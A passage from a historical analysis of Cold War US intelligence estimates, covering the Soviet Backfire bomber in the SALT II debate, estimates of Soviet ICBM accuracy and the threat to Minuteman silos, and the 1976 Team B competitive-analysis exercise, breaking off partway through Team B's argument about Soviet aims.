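Critics in Congress thought the promise was worthless. The majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee objected in a draft report that the Soviet Union had promised not to give the Backfire an ability it already had. A House panel argued that peacetime limits on how the Soviet Union used the aircraft would not matter in a war. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 400 Backfires by 1985 and estimated that they would add 25 to 30 percent to the total explosive power it could deliver.

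Defenders argued that the Soviet Union already had more than enough missiles to destroy every important American target, so the Backfire would add little. They also warned that if the United States insisted on counting it, the Soviet Union would insist on counting the American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Brown's staff considered the Backfire either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy one. Croker, an Air Force colonel, favored ratifying the treaty despite the Backfire.

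In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to make ratification depend on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one. The full Senate never voted on the treaty, which the US State Department attributes to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Croker thinks the treaty already lacked the votes. Carter announced that the United States would abide by its terms anyway.

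### What the Soviet Union did with the aircraft

In 1983 some officials suspected that the Soviet Union was building more than 30 Backfires a year. To check, photo interpreters reviewed each summer's pictures and reported their count in CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983). They found 122 new aircraft in the four years after July 1979, with yearly totals of 30, 31, 31 and 30. During the hearings Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether 31 or 32 in a year would justify abandoning the treaty. An excess of one aircraft would have meant little, because it might have rolled out a few days to either side of the counting date.

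The critics were right that the limit changed little, since output had already reached 31 in 1977–78. But the limit may have discouraged the Soviet Union from raising output further, and it gave the interpreters a definite number to check.

Team B had expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984." *The Space Review* puts the actual number in 1984 at 235. The July 1983 count is higher, at 253, including prototypes but not crashed aircraft, which suggests about 270 by early 1984. The lower figure may leave out aircraft that were no longer flying. On either count, Team B's forecast was roughly double the actual number. The Soviet Union had built about 60 by the summer of 1976, at 15 to 17 a year, so reaching 500 would have required an average of nearly 60 a year from then on. Team B pointed to photographs of a larger factory. When Keegan made the same argument, the CIA answered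 that the extra floor space might be for maintaining finished aircraft.

The high forecast also affected Team B's view of what the Backfire was for. The Soviet Union was deploying another new bomber, the smaller Fencer, against targets in Western Europe. Team B reasoned that the two forces together would be too large for targets around the Soviet borders, so some Backfires must be meant for the United States. With half as many Backfires, much of the apparent surplus disappears.

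The way the Soviet Union deployed its Backfires gives little support to the suggestion that they were waiting to attack America. In July 1983 photo interpreters counted 102 Backfires with the navy and 106 with the strategic bomber force, including those at training bases. The navy's Backfires were mainly for attacking American aircraft carriers with missiles. None of the home airfields on the interpreters' list was in the Arctic. Croker mentions reconnaissance flights from Murmansk and Anadyr in the late 1970s, so crews did use northern airfields at times, but the Soviet Union never built the tanker fleet that would have made regular missions against the United States practical.

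### Able to do it, but not built for it

In the 1976 estimate, the agencies agreed that the Backfire was "well suited" to attacking targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. The CIA judged that it was also marginally able to attack the United States, which was much more worrying. Many weapons are suited to one mission but marginally able to perform a more threatening one. Analysts can misjudge them by ignoring the second mission because it is unlikely, or by treating it as the weapon's purpose because it is possible.

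Most of the agencies outside the military argued that the Soviet Union would almost certainly improve the Backfire or deploy new tankers before assigning a large number of the aircraft to American targets. Analysts could watch for both. The military agencies objected that Soviet leaders could use the aircraft's existing range whenever they chose, without visible preparation.

Both arguments were sound, but they applied to attacks of different sizes. The Soviet Union could have sent a few dozen Backfires on one-way flights with little warning, but they would have added little to an attack by more than 2,000 missiles and would have been lost to the missions they suited best. It would have needed tankers, northern bases and practiced crews to send hundreds and get them back. In 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee judged that the United States could probably detect large-scale preparations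 but could not rule out Soviet plans to use the Backfire as a reserve. The House panel was less confident and thought the Soviet Union could improve the aircraft significantly without American sensors detecting it.

An analyst who reports only that an aircraft "can reach the United States" omits other facts policymakers need, such as how many could go, from where, with what load and whether they could return. A similar dispute over the SS-9 missile was mainly about whether its several warheads could be aimed at separate targets.

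## Estimating missile accuracy: the SS-9, the SS-19 and the threat to US silos

To judge the threat from Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s, US analysts had to estimate how close the warheads would land to their targets after a flight of more than 8,000 kilometers. This mattered most for the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which stood in hardened silos that only a very near hit could destroy. By 1978 US agencies estimated that the newest Soviet missiles had a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads should land, of 220 to 280 meters. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) used Soviet documents to put the real figure at about 350 to 430 meters. That error of roughly 150 meters was enough to make most of the Minuteman force appear vulnerable.

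### Working out accuracy from test flights

A missile on a test flight radios readings back to its engineers, including its acceleration and the moment its engines shut down. American listening posts recorded these signals, called telemetry, and radars in Iran, Turkey and Alaska tracked the flights. But analysts did not know exactly where Soviet engineers had aimed, so they could not directly measure how far each warhead had missed.

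Instead they estimated the separate causes of error and combined them. A guidance system measures acceleration and uses it to calculate the missile's speed and position. If the instruments are slightly off, the warhead begins its long unpowered fall at slightly the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. Winds and uneven wear on the heat shield add more error as it reenters the atmosphere. If the causes are independent of each other, they combine like this:

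total error = √(guidance error² + reentry error²)

Telemetry gave clues to the quality of the instruments, but analysts had to assume part of the guidance error. To use invented figures, if reentry contributes 200 meters of error, a guidance error of 300 meters gives a total of about 360 meters, while one of 150 meters gives 250. An analyst's opinion of the instruments could decide whether a missile looked dangerous to silos. In an estimate from the early 1960s, published by the US State Department, the agencies expected a CEP of about one nautical mile (1,850 meters) by mid-1965, or as little as half that if new guidance systems appeared.

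Podvig notes that the Soviet Union tested its missiles over about 6,300 kilometers, while a wartime flight would cover 8,000 to 9,000, so anyone using the tests to estimate accuracy also had to work out how much the error would grow over the longer distance. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985), the intelligence agencies generally relied on the same observations of Soviet tests but disagreed about how to interpret them.

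### What a CEP means for a silo

If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. When it equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the kill probability is 50 percent, because half of all warheads are by definition expected to land within one CEP of the target.

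If the lethal radius is 300 meters and the CEP is 250 meters, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP is 1.2, its square is 1.44, and the kill probability is 63 percent. With a CEP of 400 meters, the kill probability is 32 percent. Increasing the typical miss distance by 150 meters therefore cuts the kill probability by about half.

American calculations usually assumed that the Soviet Union would aim two warheads at each silo. The next table applies the formula to several CEPs from American analysts and Soviet documents. It keeps the lethal radius at 300 meters, although the warheads differed in explosive power.

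| CEP (meters) | Origin of the figure | Killed by one warhead | Killed by two | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | First SS-18s, from Soviet documents | 12% | 22% | 775 |
| 470 | US estimate of the first MIRVed missiles, 1974 | 25% | 43% | 568 |
| 400 | US estimate of the same missiles after 1976 | 32% | 54% | 458 |
| 370 | Improved SS-18, from Soviet documents | 37% | 60% | 402 |
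| 280 | US estimate of the improved missiles, low accuracy | 55% | 80% | 204 |
| 220 | US estimate of the improved missiles, high accuracy | 72% | 92% | 76 |

Accuracy matters much more than yield for destroying a silo. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight.

The formula leaves out missiles that fail, errors that push every warhead the same way, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. If 15 percent of warheads never arrive, two warheads aimed at each silo, with a CEP of 250 meters, destroy 79 percent of the silos instead of 86 percent.

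### The SS-9 and the pressure on the 1969 estimates

The first argument about Minuteman's safety was over how many silos one missile could attack. The SS-9 was the largest Soviet ICBM of the 1960s, and by 1969 the Soviet Union was testing a version with three warheads, the Mod 4. This version threatened three silos if Soviet crews could aim each warhead separately, which would make the missile MIRVed, but only one if the warheads always fell together. A CIA table that Garthoff reprints lists 288 SS-9 launchers in April 1972. With MIRVs on every missile, that force could have attacked 864 silos instead of 288.

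In June 1969 the estimators concluded in a draft that the Mod 4 was not a MIRV. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had recently told the public otherwise. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, asked Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, to "clarify" the passage. Helms had the chairman of the Board of National Estimates review it, and the Board changed the wording but kept the finding. Garthoff calls Kissinger's request an unprecedented interference in the estimating process.

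A few months later Laird objected, through his aide William Baroody, to a paragraph in the next draft. The estimators had written that even if Soviet leaders sought superiority, they would not find it feasible to acquire the means to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted the paragraph, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent.

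Laird's intervention probably did more harm than Kissinger's, which did not change the finding on the Mod 4. Within about a year every agency accepted that the missile had no MIRVs. Laird's intervention removed from the agreed text a judgment that readers needed to assess how serious the danger to the silos was, and left it in the estimate only as the opinion of one agency.

### The date of Minuteman's vulnerability

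The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, in 1974. US agencies thought these missiles had a CEP no better than about 470 meters and that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 meters. They used such figures to forecast when the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force. The dates in the table come from Garthoff, and the percentages come from an NIE that Podvig quotes.

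| Estimate | When Minuteman would face a high threat |
|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-73 (January 1974) | By 1982 |
| NIE 11-3/8-74 (November 1974) | 1981–85 |
| Estimates by 1978 | 1980–81 |
| NIE 11-3/8-81 (March 1982) | Already: two warheads per silo would destroy 75–80%, rising to about 90% by the mid-1980s |
| NIE 11-3/8-84/85 (1985) | Early 1990s |

Analysts brought the date forward in 1978 because of new Soviet tests. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began flying improved versions of all three missiles, with better guidance and a better post-boost vehicle, the stage that releases the warheads one by one. Garthoff reports that the SS-18 and SS-19 tests went better than analysts had expected. Podvig thinks analysts also mistook the improved missiles for the new generation they had forecast for the early 1980s. Both explanations could be true, since Soviet accuracy had improved and analysts who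 already expected a CEP of 280 meters may have been too ready to believe that the Soviet Union had reached it.

Garthoff suggests that the agencies were also overcompensating for having underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 1976 review of past NIEs, which Garthoff reprints, CIA analysts found that the agencies had expected high accuracy too soon. The Soviet documents also give the first SS-18s and SS-19s a CEP of 650 to 700 meters, much worse than the 470 meters the agencies considered possible. Any earlier underestimate must have concerned older missiles.

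### Team B's accuracy panel

In 1976 one of the outside panels in the Team B exercise reviewed the evidence on missile accuracy and challenged the agencies' view that Soviet missiles were not yet accurate enough to threaten silos. The agencies at first contested the panel's conclusions, but later NIEs generally put the CEP of the first MIRVed missiles at about 400 meters instead of 470.

Podvig's account suggests that the panel influenced the later estimates. Garthoff denies this and credits the new tests. They may be describing different changes. The tests that began in October 1977 can explain the 220 to 280 meters that the agencies assigned to the improved missiles. The change from 470 to 400 meters applied to missiles already in service, and neither account establishes what prompted it. That change also mattered less. In the table above, it raises the share of silos destroyed by two warheads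 from 43 to 54 percent, while the later figures raise it to 80 or 92 percent.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later found some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially certain technical ones. Team B may have had good reason to question how the agencies calculated accuracy. But the Soviet documents show that the agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first MIRVed missiles, and the revision increased the error.

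### The "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s many participants in the American debate assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of US ICBMs with only 210 of its own 1,400. The figure of 210 makes sense if each missile was an SS-18 with ten warheads, because together they could deliver two warheads to nearly every American silo.

The people most worried about this feared that such an advantage might lead Soviet leaders to take more risks in a crisis, even if they never attacked. American submarines and bombers would survive an attack on the silos, but the critics thought that only ICBMs could destroy the missiles the Soviet Union had held back. The president could still order an attack on Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones, and Soviet leaders would know this. The critics expected a "window of vulnerability" to open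 in the early 1980s and close when the United States deployed a new missile, the MX, later in the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) cited Kissinger as a supporter of the idea who expected the danger to last five to seven years.

In NIE 11-8-73 the agencies pointed out that the overall American deterrent would survive even if the Minuteman missiles were destroyed. In 1980 they calculated that the submarines and bombers could still destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value. An attacker would also have to coordinate about 2,000 warheads in an operation nobody had ever tried, and hope that the United States did not launch its missiles before the warheads landed.

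In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft used the old, higher estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and still judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible. It even recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. The argument for a "window of vulnerability" was therefore weak even if the Soviet missiles were as accurate as the agencies had believed.

### The SS-19 loses its accuracy

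The agencies were meanwhile revising those figures, and by early 1984, when they issued the delayed NIE for 1983, a new assessment of Soviet accuracy had weakened the case for alarm. The change reached the press in July 1985. Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* reports that the CIA had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by "better than a third," to about 400 meters, meaning that it now judged the missile less accurate. The Defense Intelligence Agency dissented in a footnote.

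Sources disagree about the earlier estimate of the SS-19's accuracy. The New York Times gives 1,000 feet, about 300 meters, while Podvig cites a revision from roughly 220 meters to 390. On either account, the SS-19 no longer appeared to be a reliable weapon against silos. A Pentagon official told Gordon that even two warheads would give low confidence of destroying a silo. With a lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 400, four warheads would be needed for a 79 percent chance of destroying one, assuming none failed. Attacking all 1,000 Minuteman silos that way would require 4,000 warheads, but the SS-19 force carried 2,160.

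Pentagon officials answered that the Soviet Union still had 3,080 warheads on SS-18s, or three for every Minuteman silo. That was reasonable if the SS-18 was as accurate as they believed, but the Soviet documents give the improved SS-18 a CEP of about 370 meters, hardly better than the SS-19's. The CIA had apparently corrected its mistake about the SS-19 but not about the SS-18. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the NIE that moved the danger to the early 1990s, the agencies expected heavy ICBMs such as the SS-18 to become still better at destroying hardened targets. In key judgments from April 1986, released by CIA (1986), they described the Soviet ability to attack US forces as "already formidable."

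By then the estimates of the late 1970s had influenced policy. In the SALT talks, the Carter administration had first focused on limiting the SS-18. After the agencies concluded in 1977 that the SS-19 was also becoming a threat to silos, the administration accepted a Soviet proposal for one overall limit on MIRVed land-based missiles. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger later cited the accuracy of both missiles when he argued for the MX.

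### The Soviet test records

Podvig's main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. They include a plot of where warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17, which shows a CEP of about 400 meters. The improved SS-18 and SS-19 were similarly accurate. The Soviet Union eventually built ICBMs with a CEP of 220 meters, but it approved their development only in 1983 and deployed them from about 1988.

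These figures have limits. Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error," which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. The plot of impacts, which needs no conversion, gives a similar result. The tests also covered less than the full wartime distance, but accuracy usually worsens with distance, so correcting for this would probably strengthen Podvig's case.

Podvig then calculated how many Minuteman silos the Soviet force could have destroyed, assuming that 85 percent of its missiles worked and that no warhead interfered with another. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, the calculation reproduced the results in the NIEs. The disagreement therefore comes from the agencies' beliefs about the missiles, not from their method of calculation.

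US analysts also overestimated how well Soviet silos would withstand an attack. Later estimates of their strength, derived from an official NATO target list, ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The documents show that in 1979 no silo was rated above 1,500 psi, and 41 percent were rated at 150 psi or less. The overestimate made the balance look worse for the United States. In 1978 US analysts thought about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, while Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived one in 1979.

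Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008) called the outlines of the story in Podvig's study "familiar enough." That is fair, since US agencies had begun correcting the accuracy figures 25 years earlier. Podvig added evidence from Soviet records showing how large the error had been.

Podvig goes too far in concluding that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. He also finds that by 1991 it had barely reached the capability that US agencies had reported a decade earlier, when they thought two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos. If so, the agencies' 1985 forecast, which put the danger in the early 1990s, was about right.

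## Setting up a rival team: the 1976 exercise

In 1976 the CIA asked three panels of experts to study the intelligence agencies' evidence on Soviet strategic forces and reach their own conclusions, a method known as competitive analysis. The experts had no part in the main National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on those forces. One panel studied missile accuracy, another studied Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers, and the third studied the aims of Soviet leaders. Officials called the panels B Teams and the NIE's drafters the A Team, but "Team B" now usually means the third panel.

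### From Foster's complaint to Bush's approval

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time group of executives, scientists and former officials, proposed the exercise. Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, had encouraged the board to send the president its views on strategic estimates. Ober (1975), in *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975*, reminded Kissinger that he had suggested this in June.

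On 8 August the members met President Ford. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), the physicist John Foster complained that the agencies had filled the 1974 estimate with firm judgments based on very few facts. He argued that they had no facts on the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 and were too sure that American missile submarines would stay safe for ten years. Foster allowed that the agencies might be right, but he wanted two teams to analyze the evidence independently on important questions. He also complained that an estimate that contradicted the Secretary of Defense's testimony to Congress was "like shooting ourselves in the foot," an objection to its effect on the budget that would apply even if the estimate were correct.

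Ford doubted that the agencies could produce competing judgments themselves, but Kissinger doubted that outsiders knew enough to do it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Kissinger had told Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit." He still suggested that the board draft a directive, and Ford agreed.

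William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted. In a letter filed with CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), he said that the criticism had reached him only on 9 September, too late to take analysts off the 1975 estimate, and that he wanted the board to read that estimate first. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) notes that the heads of the other agencies unanimously supported him. Richard Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his defense of the exercise, adds that Colby objected to outsiders "second-guessing" his staff and offered an internal review of past estimates instead.

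The board also found fault with the 1975 estimate. In April 1976 Foster, the physicist Edward Teller and Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola, repeated the proposal on its behalf. They wrote that it mattered less whether a technical judgment was correct than whether an NIE showed a busy decision maker "the range of threat possibilities." George Carver, who supervised the National Intelligence Officers, wrote in CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976) that he suspected some members of wanting to list every worst case without judging how likely each one was. Officials could then use the list to argue for hedging against all of them, which he thought defensible only if the country's resources were infinite.

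Carver still advised the CIA to cooperate. He thought several of the board's ideas were worth trying and did not want the agency to look defensive. Carver met Galvin in Chicago, then sent him a draft of the ground rules for the board to sign. George Bush, who had replaced Colby in January, approved it with the words "Let her fly!!"

Carver's memo shows that the CIA was still bargaining in May over what to accept, which casts doubt on a board staff member's later claim that the internal review was so damning that Bush had no choice. The CIA also drafted the rules, so it shares responsibility for their faults.

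### The ground rules

Leo Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President’s Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, set out twelve rules, which amount to this procedure:

1. The Director of Central Intelligence chooses three issues in consultation with the national security adviser, and chooses the B Teams in consultation with the advisory board's committee.
2. Each B Team sees all the government's information on its issue. It works separately from the NIE's drafters but to the same deadline.
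3. The two sides exchange drafts and meet to defend them, without trying to reach agreement.
4. Each side revises its draft if it wishes and comments in writing on the other's.
5. The heads of the intelligence agencies discuss all the papers, again without seeking a compromise.
6. The Director issues the NIE as usual. Selected readers also get a volume containing the B Team reports, the matching parts of the NIE and both sets of comments.
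7. The national security adviser chooses a panel of senior civilian and military readers to review the experiment.

These rules protected disagreement well. They did not require either side to make forecasts that anyone could check later.

### Who sat on the objectives panel

The CIA had little trouble staffing the two technical panels. It approached two people to lead the third before turning to Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. Kissinger would not release one from government service, and the other declined. Pipes asked whether he was supposed to judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. By his account, officials told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

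From the CIA's list of candidates, Pipes chose only Lieutenant General John Vogt, recently the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, and Brigadier General Jasper Welch, a missile specialist. He proposed nine others, and the CIA accepted seven:

- Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense
- Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the DIA
- William Van Cleave, a strategist who had served on the first SALT delegation
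- Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow
- Thomas Wolfe, a RAND specialist on Soviet military doctrine
- Seymour Weiss, a former head of the State Department's political-military bureau
- Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that members of the advisory board took an active part in selecting the teams. Pipes insists that he picked his own members and had never met anyone on the board before he took the job. Both accounts may be accurate, because the committee was describing all three teams. Bush approved the members, and Pipes does not claim that they represented a range of opinion.

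### A "lawyer's brief"

The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the participants agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief." They also agreed that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The CIA did not expect to have the team's library of documents ready until the following Monday.

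Critics later charged that the panel had reached its conclusions before seeing the evidence, and Pipes cited its work schedule to rebut them. The minutes partly support the critics, since the members had decided at the outset what was wrong with the NIE. But Graham had until recently run one of the agencies that helped write the NIEs, so he already had a basis for an opinion of them.

Most Team B members could work one to three days a week, and they had to finish by early November. They chose to reinterpret the evidence on Soviet programs and try to explain why earlier estimates had gone wrong, rather than write an alternative version of the NIE. The CIA asked them to avoid "recriminations" over its record, and they refused. Pipes compares this to the inquiry into the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, which examined NASA's management as well as the failed booster.

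His comparison is fair, and Galvin accepted the wider task when Pipes met him in September. But a part-time panel with less than three months could not do everything, and the Senate committee found that it had neglected the alternative estimate Bush and the board had agreed on.

The members also disagreed among themselves, for example over whether Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a war. For a time their general assessment seemed likely to need separate majority and minority statements, but they kept editing it until everyone could accept it. They handled their disagreements in much the same way as the NIE process, which Graham had criticized at their second meeting for forcing compromises on controversial issues.

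### The meetings between the sides

The panel on objectives met the NIE's drafters at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, the National Intelligence Officer in charge of the estimate, let his junior staff open the discussion. Some were barely out of graduate school, according to Pipes. The first speaker had hardly begun when a panel member asked him a question he could not answer.

Pipes is describing his own side's victory, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also blamed the agencies for sending junior specialists against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. A young analyst may freeze in front of generals even if his estimate is right. The rules also required written answers, which would have been a fairer test, but CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977) shows that on 12 January 1977 the drafters had still not finished their comments on the B Team's report.

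The technical panels had narrower disagreements with the agencies. Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel told a joint meeting in September that missile accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance instruments, and that nobody had data on the instruments in the SS-18 and SS-19. His panel still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the NIE assumed. The engineers on each side could argue usefully about this because they agreed on which data were missing and how those data would change the accuracy estimate.

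The Senate committee found a "mutual give-and-take" on the technical questions but very little on the broader issues of Soviet objectives. Measurements could not settle what Soviet leaders wanted. The objectives panel had also set out to argue one side, while the drafters had to represent several agencies that disagreed with one another.

The committee called the technical panels constructive, but it was judging how they had worked, not whether they were right. For the first MIRVed missiles, the estimates from Herbst's panel were further from the figures in the Soviet records than the agencies' estimates were. Two teams can argue well and still move further from the truth if both lack the same evidence.

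### What changed in the estimate

Pipes claims that his panel transformed NIE 11-3/8-76. He writes that the draft he saw in October hardly differed from earlier estimates, but that on 2 December the drafters presented the advisory board with a version that agreed with his panel on every essential point. He suspected that Bush had ordered the revision.

Stoertz denied this in a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, which had published Pipes's essay. He accepted that some changes responded to valid points from the three panels, but said the main reason for the darker outlook was continuing Soviet weapons programs. The Senate committee likewise rejected a press report that the panel had turned the NIE "around 180 degrees."

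The CIA briefing notes of December 1975 support Stoertz. The agencies had already described their new estimate as "more pessimistic" about the future than the last one six months before Bush and the board settled the ground rules. The panel therefore did not start the trend toward pessimism, though it may have strengthened it. Pipes replied that the October draft and the final text would prove his own account right, but both were still secret.

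### The leaks

On 20 October 1976, two weeks before the sides met, the *Boston Globe* described the panel's work and named some of its members. On 26 December the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Its reporter told Pipes that he had already spoken to Bush and to Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official. Lehman confirmed this and encouraged Pipes to talk. Pipes then gave a short interview. The Senate committee could not determine who had first leaked the story.

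The panel wanted more people to read its report. On 2 December, after Lehman refused to declassify it, the members discussed writing unclassified articles and using the Freedom of Information Act. This doesn't show that they leaked the report, and Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit their work.

Jimmy Carter, who was about to become president, had promised a new SALT treaty and a smaller defense budget. Many journalists and some legislators saw the exercise as an attempt to limit his choices. That explanation does not fit the timing, since the advisory board had proposed the exercise in August 1975, but whoever talked to the press in December 1976 may have had Carter in mind.

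Pipes complains that critics attacked the panel's motives and never asked whether it was right. They could hardly have checked, because the report was still secret when he wrote in 1986. The report carried a note, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that it was one part of an experiment and gave only its authors' views. Newspaper readers saw the report's conclusions but not the other part of the experiment.

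### The Senate report and its three dissenters

Pipes thought the Senate inquiry was biased from the start. Its main drafter, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and later went back to work there. According to Pipes, the first draft accused the panel of conspiring with the advisory board and of leaking to the press. Pipes, Nitze and Graham sent in rebuttals, and the committee dropped the personal charges before it published its summary in February 1978.

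The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review of the NIEs legitimate and wanted more of it. Its main criticism was that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. It also found that officials had supervised the panel loosely and had wrongly cast the intelligence agencies as "doves," when the agencies' views varied widely.

The committee also criticized the NIE. It judged the discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful," and thought both sides had concentrated too much on weapons. It recommended that a group of estimators replace the individual National Intelligence Officers, and that future outside panels be broadly representative. It also recommended that estimates state their assumptions and point out where they depart from earlier estimates. The committee did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

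Gary Hart, a Democrat, was one of three senators who added separate views. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the NIE bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department. He thought worst-case analysis had real value but should not be the mainstay of an NIE. Carver's memo and Foster's remark about the budget give Hart's charge some support. But Foster was not only asking for bleaker conclusions, since he had also asked the agencies to make the best case both for and against a decision.

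Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that judging an estimate means asking whether it is true. He thought the NIEs had been out of touch with the Soviet buildup for ten years, and he wanted separate teams that would each make the best case they could from the evidence. Wallop was right that good procedure does not guarantee a good estimate, as the accuracy panel shows. But in 1978 nobody could check most of what the two sides disagreed about, while the committee could still judge whether the contest had been fair.

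Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, defended the choice of members, and Pipes quoted him at length in 1986. Moynihan argued that if the purpose was to find out why the NIEs had underestimated Soviet forces, it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had doubted the missile gap.

Moynihan's example weakens his argument, because by 1962 the agencies had stopped believing in a missile gap and were about to forecast too few missiles. A panel of skeptics would probably have pushed those forecasts even lower. In 1976 the CIA picked critics of the low forecasts of the 1960s just as the agencies were starting to predict new Soviet weapons too early. One participant in the September joint meeting, whose name the CIA has blacked out, described the NIEs' errors as cyclical, with underestimates following overestimates.

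The stronger part of the defense is that a rival team does not have to be balanced, because its job is to make the best case against the official view. Courts also rely on one-sided arguments, but they have a lawyer on each side and a judge, whereas the 1976 exercise had an advocate on only one side.

It is unclear what Bush thought of the exercise. Pipes recalls that Bush told Congress he strongly favored competitive analysis. Wikipedia's article *Team B* quotes Bush as concluding that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy." He may have liked the idea but regretted how it turned out.

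### Choices for anyone commissioning a rival team

A commissioner who wants advocates should appoint them on both sides. In 1976 that would have meant adding another panel to argue that the NIE exaggerated the threat. The balanced panel that the Senate committee preferred is better suited to judging than to advocacy, because members asked to argue a case together might settle on a compromise. *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, proposed a new outside team about every second year, with different members each time. Changing the members would help only if some of the new ones expected the estimates to exaggerate the threat.

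The question has to be narrow enough to answer in the time available, and both sides should have it in writing. Pipes told his panel at its first meeting that it had no fixed mandate, and that perhaps this was just as well. He and his colleagues later suggested a good way to keep the study of past errors separate. Each major estimate would have an annex reviewing the forecasts of the previous two to ten years, and analysts who had not written those forecasts would prepare it.

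Giving both sides the same evidence was right, but they also needed enough time to use it. The air defense panel reported that it had more data than it could evaluate before the deadline.

A scoring rule would have made the contest more useful. Suppose each side had given the probability that the Soviet Union would build at least 400 Backfires by early 1984. A common way to score such a forecast is:

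penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Soviet Union built far fewer than 400. With invented probabilities, a team that had given 80 percent would score 0.64, and one that had given 20 percent would score 0.04. One forecast proves little, but several dozen would begin to show whose assumptions worked better. Forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they give the probability they believe, so even a team of advocates would have a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

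Both sides should expect leaks and agree in advance on a short public statement. Pipes suggested one in 1976, but officials refused. Pipes and colleagues also wanted future teams to report directly to the president, with other agencies free to criticize only afterward. This would stop officials from softening a report, but the president would read the team's attack before the agencies' reply, so the 1976 plan to put both arguments in one volume was better.

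Finally, the commissioner should name the judges before the work begins and give them a deadline. The 1976 rules postponed choosing them until the reports were finished. On 12 January 1977, eight days before Ford left office, the CIA still listed the review panel as a step to be completed. Neither Pipes nor the Senate committee mentions the panel ever meeting.

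## Inferring intentions: Team B's argument about Soviet aims

Team B's panel on objectives concluded in 1976 that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Photographs and measurements could not show this, so the panel inferred it from Soviet writings, Russian history and the weapons themselves.

### The argument, step by step

Team B never laid out its case as a formal argument, but the report that CIA later released contains one, with five premises:

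1. Soviet leaders want a world of communist states that answers to Moscow. They mean what they tell their own officials, because a dictatorship that misled them about its goals would disorganize itself.
2. Soviet military doctrine treats nuclear weapons as usable instruments of policy. After a debate in the 1960s, Soviet leaders rejected the idea that nuclear war would be suicide for both sides and decided that they could win one.
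3. The Soviet Union is building more than it needs to deter an attack. It has missiles suited to destroying American ones, civilian shelters, hardened command posts, and large research programs on missile defense and on finding submarines.
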